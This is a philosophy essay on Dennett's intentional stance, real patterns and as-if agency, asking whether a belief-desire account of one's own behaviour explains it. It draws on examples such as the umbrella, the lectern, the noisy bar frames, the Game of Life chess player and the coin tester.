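# The intentional stance and as-if agency: can a model of one's own behaviour explain it?

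## Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires

People usually explain what they do by naming something they believed or wanted, as in "I took the umbrella because I thought it would rain." This is a self-explanation, a system's own account of why it did what it did. Most listeners take it to mean that the speaker's belief about rain caused her to take the umbrella.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) defended an account of belief that makes this reading less obvious. He held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways an observer can reliably predict by treating the believer as a rational agent who has them. He called this strategy the intentional stance. ("Intentional" here refers to the way thoughts are about things, and has little to do with acting on purpose.) If Dennett was right, the woman with the umbrella is modelling herself, as an onlooker could, as an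 agent who expects rain and wants to stay dry, and the model fits what she did. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether a model that merely fits can be a good explanation, and the same question arises for a machine that gives reasons for its output.

Any answer has to start with ascription, which means attributing a belief, desire or goal to a system, and with the alternative ways of predicting behaviour.

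### The chess computer and the alarm clock

Dennett set out the alternatives in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His example is a chess player who wants to know their computer opponent's next move.

One option is to take the physical stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. The player would trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the machine's printed reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice. People take the physical stance towards a computer mostly when something is obviously wrong, such as when they predict that it won't respond because it is unplugged.

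A player who has a copy of the program can take the design stance instead, which means predicting a system from what it is designed to do, without regard to its physical make-up. She works out the machine's move by following the instructions by hand. She has to know the design, and her prediction may be wrong if the machine does not work as designed. Often a rough knowledge of the design is enough. In a later essay, *True Believers* (1981), Dennett pointed out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, with no idea whether a spring or a battery drives it. The computer scientist John McCarthy retold the example in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990) as a clock in a motel, which wakes a traveller who has never thought about how it works. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the method fails, and one has to go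 back to physics to predict what the clock will do.

According to Dennett, by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the aim of winning, the rules and the state of the board, and to expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The player does not need to know anything about circuits or code, but she assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so she can go wrong in more ways than from the design stance. She may misjudge what information the machine has or be too weak a player to find the best move, the position may have no single best move, or the program may have a blind spot. The stance still narrows the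 possibilities. Dennett reckoned that of the many legal moves in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen are worth considering.

Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, describe the choice among the stances as a trade-off between efficiency and accuracy. An observer moves from the physical stance to the design stance, and from there to the intentional stance, to make predictions with less work, and moves back when the predictions fail. They also show that Dennett used "design" in two ways, which complicates this ordering. Sometimes the observer only assigns functions to parts, as when someone buys an old flat-iron to use as a doorstop, regardless of what its maker intended. At other times, as with the chess program, the observer reasons about what the designers had in mind, and so takes the intentional stance towards the designers while taking the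 design stance towards the machine. The difference hardly matters for predicting a clock, but it matters for explaining rational agents in terms of design, because the second use already assumes a rational designer.

McCarthy objected to a different part of the scheme, Dennett's 1971 claim that malfunctions are predictable from the physical stance alone. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's essay appeared in print, he replied that not every malfunction requires the physical stance. Someone who notices that an alarm clock runs slow can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. He thought human failures are often predictable in the same way, as the results of a false belief or of stubbornly pursuing a subgoal that conflicts with a main goal. His point holds for steady faults that somebody has already noticed; nobody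 could have predicted from the design that the clock would start to lose time. The correction is still important for explaining human action, because people make mistakes constantly, and it would be odd if beliefs and desires could no longer explain their behaviour whenever they did.

### How an observer ascribes beliefs and desires

The chess player could read the machine's goal and information off the rules and the board, but an observer of people or animals has to work them out. Dennett's *True Believers* gives the fullest account of how. The observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, the observer predicts that the system will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. In many cases, though not all, a little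 practical reasoning from those beliefs and desires is enough to predict a single act.

Dennett makes "ought to have" more precise with a working rule for beliefs, which is to attribute to a system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. People in a room could easily find out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but hardly anyone forms a belief about it, because hardly anyone cares. When a fact does matter to someone and was in plain view, observers are very reluctant to accept that the person didn't know it. A man who watched someone load a gun, for example, will have trouble persuading anybody that he did not know it was loaded. The rule attributes somewhat too many beliefs, since people forget even important things.

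The main rule also yields only true beliefs, but everyone has some false ones. Dennett's supplementary rule is that an observer who attributes a false belief must explain how the system came to hold it. The explanation will include a source of error, such as an illusion, a lapse of memory or another person's lie, but will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may falsely believe that there is a snake on the barstool because of his true beliefs that he seems to see one, that he is sitting in a bar, and that the stool is less than a yard away. Dennett guessed that the main rule would cover all but a small part of anyone's beliefs, perhaps all but a tenth, though he doubted that anyone could count them.

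The observer starts by attributing basic desires for survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, which usually need no further explanation. From these, the observer derives desires for whatever the system believes is good for it or is the best means to its other ends. Strange or self-destructive desires require a special explanation, as false beliefs do. Speech lets the observer attribute much more specific desires. For example, nobody could guess from behaviour alone that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette. But saying what one wants can also change what one wants.

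The observer must also decide how rational to assume the system is. Dennett starts from the ideal, an agent that believes everything its beliefs imply and never believes a contradiction, and revises downward as circumstances require. In practice the observer need only suppose that the system draws the conclusions that bear on its present situation. In his 1971 paper, Dennett explains why he starts from the ideal with the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the left-hand hole and cheese at the right-hand one. Anyone would predict that the mouse goes right, but this assumes that the mouse combines its belief that there is a cat on the left with its belief that it had better not go where a cat is. If the observer doesn't assume this, the mouse might do anything, and the ascribed beliefs don't help predict its behaviour.

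When a prediction fails, people first look for something the agent did not know (he must not have heard) or reconsider how much it cares about its various goals, before they conclude that it is irrational. If failures keep mounting, each repair makes the scheme more cumbersome, until the observer stops assuming rationality and falls back on the design stance. Dennett would not shorten this process by building a fixed allowance for error into the theory of belief. If poor chess players made, on average, three illegal moves a game without noticing, they would still be playing chess badly, not playing another game whose rules permit three illegal moves.

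### The umbrella, step by step

Suppose that a woman hears on the radio at breakfast that heavy showers are forecast by nine. She walks to work, and her umbrella is by the front door. An observer who wants to predict what she will carry treats her as rational and asks what she ought to believe. She has heard the forecast and it concerns her walk, so she believes that it will probably rain. She also believes that the umbrella is by the door and that umbrellas keep off rain. She presumably has no belief about how many ribs the umbrella has, though she could count them. Comfort is on the basic list of desires, and staying dry is a means to it. The observer can therefore conclude, before she leaves, that she will take the umbrella.

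If she leaves without her umbrella, the observer first checks what information reached her. The kettle may have drowned out the forecast, or she may dislike carrying things more than getting wet. If she takes it on a day when the forecast was dry, the observer looks for how she came to believe falsely that it would rain, and might find that the radio had repeated yesterday's bulletin. She believed correctly that the radio had announced rain and that such announcements are usually right, and her one false belief came from those true ones.

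Her own sentence, "I took the umbrella because I thought it would rain", names only the belief. The listener supplies the desire to stay dry by assuming that people want what they ought to want. This can go wrong because different beliefs and desires can lead to the same act. A woman who takes an umbrella to return it to a colleague may have no view about the weather. Dennett illustrated the difficulty in 1971 with a man standing under a tree. To infer that the man believes it is raining, an observer must assume that he wants to stay dry, and to infer that he wants to stay dry, the observer must assume that he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett concluded that an observer must ascribe beliefs and desires together, and stops the regress by a general presumption that people have the ones they ought to have in their circumstances.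 In his comments, McCarthy was not convinced that every ascription of a belief requires an ascription of a goal, and he suspected that Dennett demanded overly complete structures to win over behaviourists.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had a more basic complaint, that claims about belief and desire are too easy to fit to any data. Dennett replied that he was willing to bet that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. That prediction could be tested and could fail. But in the same passage he conceded a good deal to Skinner. The prediction would hold equally well of Martians, if they could converse with us, because it assumes only that the subjects are competent and doesn't describe how they do arithmetic. In Dennett's phrase, a theorist who explains behaviour this way "takes out a loan of intelligence", and a finished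 psychology has to repay the loan by describing mechanisms that are not themselves intelligent. By this standard, the woman's remark about the rain makes her act intelligible but doesn't explain how she came to be the sort of system that takes umbrellas when it should.

### Why the lectern is not an agent

The procedure works on many things besides people. Dennett cites clams that keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" the danger has passed, apple varieties that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning about what lightning "wants". He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour is reliably and extensively predictable from the intentional stance. In 1971 he added that such a system need not really have beliefs; one could call them "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions. But ten years later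 he held that any such system is a believer in the fullest sense.

That stronger claim is a form of interpretationism, the view that having a belief or desire consists in being best interpreted as having it. Dennett himself raised an obvious objection, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does, so the prediction is correct. If correct prediction is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one and the concept is empty.

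Dennett excludes the lectern because ascribing a belief and a desire to it adds no predictive power. Everybody already knew that it would not move, and he chose the belief and desire to fit. Nothing in the lectern's situation favoured them over other explanations, such as that it dreaded the door or was asleep. The observer of the woman at breakfast, by contrast, derived her belief from what she had heard and her desire from what people generally want, and used them to predict what she would do.

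Dennett held that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work if adopted is an objective fact about the system. He was responding to the objection that predictive power depends on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely gains nothing by attributing beliefs to it, while someone who doesn't understand machinery gains something, and it would be absurd if the thermostat were a believer for one of them and not for the other. Dennett agreed that this would be intolerable. He later used the term "real pattern" for objective facts of this kind, meaning a regularity that allows someone to describe data more briefly than by listing them item by item.

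In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter condition, under which talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that have nothing else in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover all the facts, so a desire for food would explain nothing further. An animal that stalks, digs, climbs or waits in response to quite different sights and smells does meet the condition. The only thing these episodes share is that the animal could do something to get food, or was in surroundings resembling ones where it could, and did what would be likely to work. Bennett's condition excludes the lectern, which does only one thing. He meant it to exclude the thermostat as well, which Dennett was content to leave at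 the bottom of a continuous scale. Another advantage of the condition is that it doesn't depend on what anyone happened to know in advance.

Neither test requires looking inside the system for its beliefs. A system that passes shows at least as-if agency, meaning that it behaves as a rational agent with certain goals and beliefs would, whether or not being an agent requires anything more.

### Story and reconstruction

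The lectern example raises a worry about self-explanation. We already know that a lectern will stay put when we attribute a belief and a desire to it. Similarly, a woman explaining why she took an umbrella already knows that she took it when she names a belief and a desire that fit.

The woman has a standing that the lectern's interpreter lacks. In his 1971 paper, Dennett argued that the concept of belief has a use only where people's beliefs are mostly correct and people mostly believe what they say they believe. By convention, we therefore treat speakers as special authorities on their own minds. The woman need not study her own conduct before saying that she expected rain. But if somebody challenges her sincerity or her self-knowledge, Dennett wrote, she must defend herself by appealing to her behaviour. If her statements contradict one another, a listener can either overrule her or attribute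 an irrational set of beliefs to her, and Dennett thought neither course was stable.

Her sentence might be a post hoc story, an account made after the act to make it intelligible, with no check that it names what produced the act. Such a story can be true. It can also be a confabulation, a sincere account that is ill-grounded without the speaker realising it. Finding out whether the story names what produced the act would take an intervention, which means changing one factor while holding the others fixed to see whether the behaviour changes. Here, someone could keep the same kitchen and the same umbrella by the door, but change the forecast to sunshine.

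Or her sentence might be shorthand for a formal reconstruction, an account in a stated formalism from which the behaviour can be derived and further behaviour predicted. A very simple one would run as follows. Let *p* be the probability that she gives to rain, *w* the cost to her of getting wet without an umbrella, and *c* the cost of carrying one. She takes the umbrella whenever

*p* × *w* > *c*.

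If a woman minds getting wet five times as much as carrying an umbrella, she takes the umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above one in five. This rule explains why she took it on a morning when the forecast was 70 per cent, and predicts that she will leave it at home when the forecast is 10 per cent. If the rule covered everything she might see and hear, it would be a policy, a complete rule for what a system would do after any sequence of inputs.

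McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical counterpart to Dennett's informal idea. They represent a system as a random process with inputs and outputs, and define what it means to interpret that process as having states that combine something like belief with something like desire. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) starts from the system's internal dynamics. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical problem in which an agent must choose actions over time without seeing the full state of the world. The proposed test is whether the system's dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as an agent that holds beliefs about the hidden state and acts optimally on them, whereas Dennett would compare how well the different stances predict.

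## When a pattern of beliefs and desires is real

Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern settles only one case. He held that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact about a system. If so, there should be a general way to tell a regularity that is really in someone's behaviour from one that an observer has read into it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test taken from information theory.

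Dennett began by complaining that philosophers thought beliefs must either exist, like viruses, or not exist, like banshees. He preferred to compare a belief to a centre of gravity, a mathematical point that nobody will find by cutting an object open but that physicists and engineers rely on all the time. Critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, since it is strictly false that the Earth and the Moon attract each other as two point masses. Fred Dretske thought they were perfectly real, since the combined gravitational force does act through a point.

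Dennett answered that points are easy to define. He defined his "lost sock centre" as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as any centre of gravity and has an equal claim to exist as an abstract point. But scientists take centres of gravity seriously because they help to represent real forces, while the lost sock centre is useless. Dennett set aside the question of whether abstract points exist and asked whether beliefs are more like centres of gravity or the lost sock centre.

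### Bars, dots and bits

Dennett's main example is a set of six pictures, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A computer program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, and then added varying amounts of random noise to the frames. In one frame the bars are almost perfect. In two others the noise is 25 per cent and the bars are still visible. The last frame looks like pure noise.

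To decide whether the bars are really there, Dennett imagined sending a frame to somebody else. The sender can list every dot as black or white, which takes 900 bits, one per dot. This list, the bit map, works for any frame. The sender can also describe the bars and then list the exceptions, which is much shorter for a clean frame. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if nothing shorter than the series itself will describe it exactly. Dennett turned this definition around and held that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

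A sender might try to cheat by naming the frames A to F and transmitting a single letter. Dennett replied that a description has to belong to a general system, and a system that named every possible 900-dot frame would need names as long as the bit map. Someone who explains the lectern's behaviour by a belief and a desire cheats in much the same way, because both were made up for that one object. The explanation is also longer than simply saying that the lectern stays put.

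Dennett gave no bit counts for his frames, but they are easy to work out from a standard formula of information theory, and they show how much noise a pattern can survive. Suppose that noise flips a fraction *p* of the dots at random. The receiver, who knows about the bars, still needs to learn which dots are wrong. An efficient code for this takes on average about *H*(*p*) bits per dot, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

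This quantity, the binary entropy, is zero when there are no errors and reaches one when half the dots are wrong, because each dot is then as unpredictable as a coin toss. Encoding the exceptions in a whole frame therefore takes about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits.

| Dots flipped | *H*(*p*) | Bits for the exceptions | Bits left to describe the bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 422 | 478 |
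| 25% | 0.811 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 1 | 900 | 0 |

If the description of the bars takes 50 bits, including it no longer shortens the message once noise reaches about 36 per cent. At 50 per cent, the whole message is slightly longer than the bit map, as Dennett said of his last frame. He accepted that this frame has no pattern, even though the same program produced all the frames, because he thought the phrase "indiscernible pattern" was close to self-contradictory.

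The choice of code matters too. Dennett imagined a sender who lists the exceptions by number (dot 57, dot 88 and so on). A number up to 900 takes about ten bits, so at 10 per cent noise the ninety exceptions would take about 900 bits, as many as the bit map itself. At 25 per cent, the list would be two and a half times as long as the bit map. The frames with 25 per cent noise pass the test only because a better code exists, whether or not the sender knows it. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, describe the general method, a two-part code that gives a model of the data and then the noisy remainder. With the best model, the two parts together are about as short as the shortest computer program that prints the data, whose length is the data's Kolmogorov complexity.

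A pattern can be present even if some observers can't see it. If a noisy image is converted into a string of letters and digits, most people will see no order in the string, though no information has been lost. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both kinds of position equally hard to remember.

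The test also depends on how much data there is. Whether a woman takes her umbrella on one morning is a single bit, and no account of her beliefs and desires is shorter than that. But suppose the message covers a year of mornings, sender and receiver both have the forecasts, and the rule "she takes it when the chance of rain is above one in five" fails on one morning in ten. The exceptions then take about 365 × 0.469, or 171 bits, and even with a short statement of the rule the message is well below the 365 bits needed to record each morning separately. By Dennett's criterion the pattern of belief and desire is real, but it is a pattern in a long run of behaviour, whereas people explaining themselves are usually explaining a single action.

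### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Time moves in ticks, and a cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off. This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it from the physical stance can predict the next state of the grid without error.

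Some arrangements of cells are worth naming. Five live cells in a certain shape form a glider, which reappears after four ticks in the same shape, a little further along a diagonal. Another arrangement, an eater, can destroy a glider that runs into it. People who use these names treat the arrangements as things that persist and move, though no cell moves. They can predict what happens faster than by calculating every cell, but their predictions hold only if no other live cells interfere.

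One could in principle build a universal computer in the Game of Life from enough gliders and eaters. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. The machine could run a chess program. An onlooker who had no idea what it was would see a haze of dots. But someone who guessed that it was playing chess, and worked out which groups of dots stood for which moves, could find White's best move and use it to predict the next stream of gliders, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. This shortcut is riskier than the full calculation, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine mid-game.

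Dennett also called this saving compression, but unlike the bars in the frames, the chess interpretation saves calculation. The receiver can rebuild a frame exactly from the bars and the list of exceptions, whereas nobody could rebuild ten trillion cells from the information that White is about to take a rook. The Life world also already had a complete and fairly short description, because Conway's rule and the starting grid fix everything that will ever happen. Dennett took high-level models to be compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour because they are much simpler than low-level ones. Tyler Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this interpretation and undermines the traditional case for real patterns.

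### What the Martians miss

If the intentional stance is useful mainly because it saves work, a being that can do any amount of work might not need it. Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett. In his example, Martians predict everything people do from the positions of particles, and never think of anyone as wanting or believing anything. People would then count as believers for one another but not for the Martians.

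In *True Believers*, Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. He imagined them watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predicting exactly how his fingers would move as he dialled and how his vocal cords would vibrate. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had moved his fingers differently or if another broker had placed the order. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, like someone who has examined one spark plug in every detail but does not realise that a different device in the same socket would also run the engine.

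Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband seems to be bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the path of every vehicle involved, including one that Mr Gardner will narrowly avoid at a junction five miles away. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian because the human did none of these calculations.

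A defender of the Martians could say that they can calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand. They could, and if they did this often enough they would find a huge and physically varied collection of movements that all lead to the same trade. What the movements have in common is that each is a way of ordering 500 shares. Martians who sorted them that way would have discovered the pattern that Dennett said was there. This argument is stronger than the one from the chess player because it rests on which differences would have mattered to the outcome, not on anybody's need for a shortcut. Dennett also noticed a flaw in his story. A Martian who bets against a human already treats his opponent as having beliefs, and Martians who observe and theorise can hardly avoid treating themselves that way.

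### Jones, Brown and Ella

The criterion allows the same data to contain more than one real pattern. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett has two people, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on plain bars and allows for many mistakes. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and allows for being wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown thinks Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would not be winning money if the pattern were an illusion, and that a simple rule lets him place more bets. Dennett thought both patterns were real. The better one to use depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation is practical. Engineers make the same kind of choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. Ordinary thinking about causes may involve a similar compromise. In *Building Compressed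 Causal Models of the World*, Kinney and Lombrozo concluded from their experiments that people trade informativeness against compression when they evaluate causal claims.

Jones and Brown then turn to a person called Ella. Each has his own account of what she believes and wants. The accounts agree in outline but differ in places, so the two men sometimes bet differently on what she will do. Often both are right, and when both are wrong, each attributes the error to noise. When they disagree, each wins some of the time, and neither can find anything in the results that would help him improve his account. In the most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not.

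Dennett denied that Brown must have understood Ella better if his prediction turns out to be right. Jones can treat his own failure as noise, which is no more evasive than Brown doing the same when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. The evidence in the last moments before the act would certainly favour Brown. But anyone who predicted the act from such details would have dropped to the design or physical stance, and both men had agreed to ignore details of that kind for the sake of practical prediction. Dennett concluded that two quite different accounts of a person's beliefs could describe equally real patterns, with no deeper fact that makes one account correct.

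Some interpretations can still be ruled out. An interpreter who insists that a woman did not know a gun was loaded, because some fantasy made her take the bullets for chocolates in foil, has effectively been refuted. Dennett stipulated that both accounts of Ella predict well over the long run and that neither man can learn from his defeats, but he did not show that any real person fits this description. Ten years earlier, in *True Believers*, he had called radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being a practically negligible possibility. Ella's case is milder, since her interpreters agree on most things, but for most real people more evidence would probably break the tie.

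Suppose, though, that Ella's case is as Dennett describes it, and no deeper fact decides between Jones's account of her and Brown's. She orders the lobster and says that she felt like celebrating, which fits Jones's account. Brown says that she is careful with money and that the lobster was a lapse. Ella cannot settle the matter by reporting a deeper fact, since there is none to report. Her remark is a further piece of behaviour that both men have to accommodate, and Brown can dismiss it as noise. He cannot do this often, because by Dennett's own argument of 1971, an account that rejects most of Ella's statements is a poor one. She also remembers far more of her own past than either man has seen, so her explanation may well pick out a real pattern in what she does. It would still not show that Brown's pattern is unreal, and each man is readiest to ignore her explanations of the acts on which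 the two accounts disagree, which is where they would help most.

### What produces the pattern

Nearly everyone in the debate agreed that people predict one another very successfully by ascribing beliefs and desires. Dennett sorted his opponents by how they explained this success.

Jerry Fodor thought that the pattern in behaviour is a blurred copy of a much cleaner pattern in the brain, where beliefs are formulae in an inner "language of thought". A person would then be like the program that made the frames, which starts with perfect bars and then adds noise. In a person, the noise comes from accidents of performance and observation. On this view, if neuroscientists found no such formulae, beliefs would not be real.

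Dennett used another set of frames to show that sharp edges can also arise from a smooth pattern. He started with clusters of black dots, thickest at five places across the frame, with no edges anywhere. A program then repeatedly picked a vertical window three dots high at random and made all its dots match the majority. After many rounds edges appeared, and the result looked much like the bars. Dennett thought that putting beliefs into words has a similar effect. Brain activity is complicated and continuous, but words are discrete, so what people say makes their beliefs look more definite than they are. In a comic example from *True Believers*, a diner asks for some baked beans and the waiter wants to know how many. Ella's remark about celebrating may likewise be much more precise than whatever led her to order the lobster.

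Dennett argued that behaviour can be orderly even if no orderly set of sentences produces it, because evolution and learning favour systems that behave sensibly. The shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics although the bird contains no statement of them, and a person can likewise reason well without consulting rules.

Paul Churchland gave much the same account of where the pattern comes from. He compared a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. But he expected neuroscientists to find a far better pattern, and scientists then to stop talking about beliefs. Dennett agreed that a sufficiently detailed description of the brain would predict more, but he doubted that anyone would want to use it, since at its most detailed it becomes another bit map.

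Donald Davidson, like Dennett, thought that when we attribute beliefs to a person, we are measuring something spread through their dispositions to behave. For Davidson, two acceptable interpretations of the same person state the same facts in different ways, as the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales do. Dennett thought this comparison failed for Ella. Fahrenheit temperatures convert exactly into Celsius, so using different scales would never lead two people to bet against each other on the weather.

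As Dennett read him, Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. On this view, people may find the intentional stance successful because they all play the same game and encourage one another in it. Dennett asked how Rorty would then distinguish it from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. Dennett himself answered that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them to others. This is a good reply to the idea that the predictive success is an illusion, but it doesn't decide between Fodor's explanation of the success and Dennett's, because the interpreter would win bets under either one.

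### Whether a shorter description explains

Suñé and Martínez later pointed out that the criterion shows that a compressible file contains some pattern, but not which one. Scientists are usually interested in partial patterns, such as stretches of DNA in which one pair of letters is unusually common, and these fall well short of describing the whole genome. Overlapping patterns may also convey the same information, so it would help to have a rule for leaving out the redundant ones.

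McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, goes much further and denies that the criterion separates real patterns from bogus ones, because any set of data is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder. In one set of measurements of sea height, for example, oceanographers find a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation, and a difference of some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, which they attribute to unevenness in the Earth's gravity. They also find local differences of a fraction of a metre due to tides, winds and currents. Oceanographers studying one of these patterns treat the others as noise.

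McAllister objects that compression can pick out the wrong pattern. Suppose that a cause produces a pattern in a set of data, and that the shortest description of the data uses that pattern. If everything else that affects the measurements changes, the shortest description can instead use a different pattern, one that by assumption nothing produced, even though the original cause and its pattern are still present. He thinks successful prediction is no better as a test, because a pattern that fails in new data is still present there with more noise, and any limit on the amount of noise would be arbitrary. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, because everything in the data has some cause in the world.

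Dennett could have accepted much of this. He required only that a real pattern give a description shorter than the bit map, not the shortest one possible, and he had already conceded that noise can wipe out a pattern while the process behind it is still running. The noise limit need not be arbitrary either, since it can be set where someone betting on the pattern would do no better than chance and so make no money. McAllister's complaint is fair where he wants patterns to be evidence of particular causes, because we can infer little about what produced the data from the length of a description. Dennett died before he could answer him. Millhouse, an editor of the volume that includes McAllister's essay, recalled in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett had planned to respond to every chapter.

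In 2007, James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to tighten the criterion. They required that a real pattern support predictions beyond the data in which it was first found, and that no more economical pattern make it redundant. They measured economy by logical depth, which is roughly the computing time needed to unpack a short description, so their version takes account of saved computation, as in the example of the Life chess player. It was also meant to stop reality from depending on how much noise an observer tolerates, which would mean that either Jones's pattern or Brown's is not real. McAllister objects that they give no reason to think that only one pattern in a set of data reflects something in the world. Suñé and Martínez argue that the definition fails to exclude redundant patterns as Ladyman and Ross intended, and propose a replacement based on how much shorter the description of one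 thing becomes when another is already known.

The defenders who have developed Dennett's idea furthest rely less on compression. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, applies the idea to a box of fluid. Physicists can describe the contents as about 10²⁴ atoms or as a continuous fluid, and can derive the fluid equations from the atomic ones. Wallace considers the fluid a real pattern in the behaviour of the atoms because theories that refer to it predict reliably and explain a great deal. He calls this principle Dennett's Criterion, and grants that it only partly explains how the objects of different theories are related. Mulder (2024) objects that the principle relies on a pragmatic notion of usefulness, and thinks that its justification depends on a strong form of naturalism.

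Wallace's version may suit physics, but it is of little help in deciding whether beliefs explain behaviour. If explanatory power is part of what makes a pattern real, we have to show that ascriptions of belief explain behaviour before we can call the pattern real, so it would be circular to use the pattern's reality as evidence that they do.

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, adds a requirement that is easier to apply. Scientists accept an object when they can detect it in several independent ways, as they accepted atoms once different methods gave the same count. He thinks the Game of Life is misleading here, because gliders show up in only one kind of data. A belief can meet this requirement. A woman who thinks it will rain may take her umbrella, bring in the washing and tell her neighbour to do the same. Bennett's condition, that talk of beliefs must unify episodes with nothing else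 in common, is very similar.

Without such variety, a pattern can pass Dennett's test and explain nothing. Suppose the woman's neighbour also walks to work, and on 95 mornings out of a hundred they make the same decision about an umbrella. Given a record of what he did, her year takes about 105 bits to describe, compared with 171 using the rule based on forecasts. His umbrella is therefore the better predictor of hers. But she has never noticed it, and would have taken her own even if he had stayed in bed. Dennett claimed that a predictive pattern of belief and desire also has causal power, but predictive success cannot show that her belief about the rain has causal power any more than it can show that her neighbour's umbrella does.

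## Whether the inside of the system matters

A good predictor of someone's behaviour need not cause it, as the neighbour's umbrella shows. One response is to look inside the woman for whatever made her take her own umbrella, and to say that she believed it would rain only if the right kind of internal state was there. Dennett's account doesn't require such a state. Critics replied with examples of systems that behave just as believers do but, they claimed, believe nothing.

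### Thirsty lawns and coin machines

The American philosopher John Searle put the complaint in terms of intentionality, or aboutness. A thirsty man's want is about water whether or not anybody interprets him, and Searle called this intrinsic intentionality. A gardener who says that her lawn is thirsty means only that it behaves, in one respect, as if it wanted water, which is as-if intentionality. The words in an encyclopedia have meaning only because people use them to mean something, so philosophers call their intentionality derived. Searle held that a computer program could give a machine only the as-if and derived kinds, however well the machine behaved. If he was right, a machine that prints "I did it because I wanted X" has no actual want to report.

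Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, replied with the example of a coin tester on an American drinks machine. The tester goes into a certain state when somebody inserts a quarter, and occasionally when somebody inserts a worthless metal disc. Accepting the disc counts as a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine want quarters. Panama has a coin, the quarter-balboa, of the same size, weight and metal as the quarter. If a Panamanian drinks company picks the tester because it accepts these coins, the same state comes to mean that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, even though nothing inside the tester has changed.

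Searle could accept all this, because the tester is an artefact. So could Jerry Fodor, who told Dennett that this was one thing Searle had got right. But both rejected Dennett's claim that people's thoughts get their meaning in the same way.

To support it, Dennett imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must sleep in a capsule for the four hundred years until then. She builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Other people's robots will compete with hers, so it must make its own plans and alliances, and some of its projects may go against her interests. On Searle's view, the robot only seems to plan and decide, and any meaning its states have comes from her purposes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described animals in very similar terms, as survival machines that preserve their genes. If the robot's goals are derived because it exists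 to protect the sleeper, then human goals are derived too, because human bodies exist to protect genes. Dennett concluded that nobody has underived intentionality.

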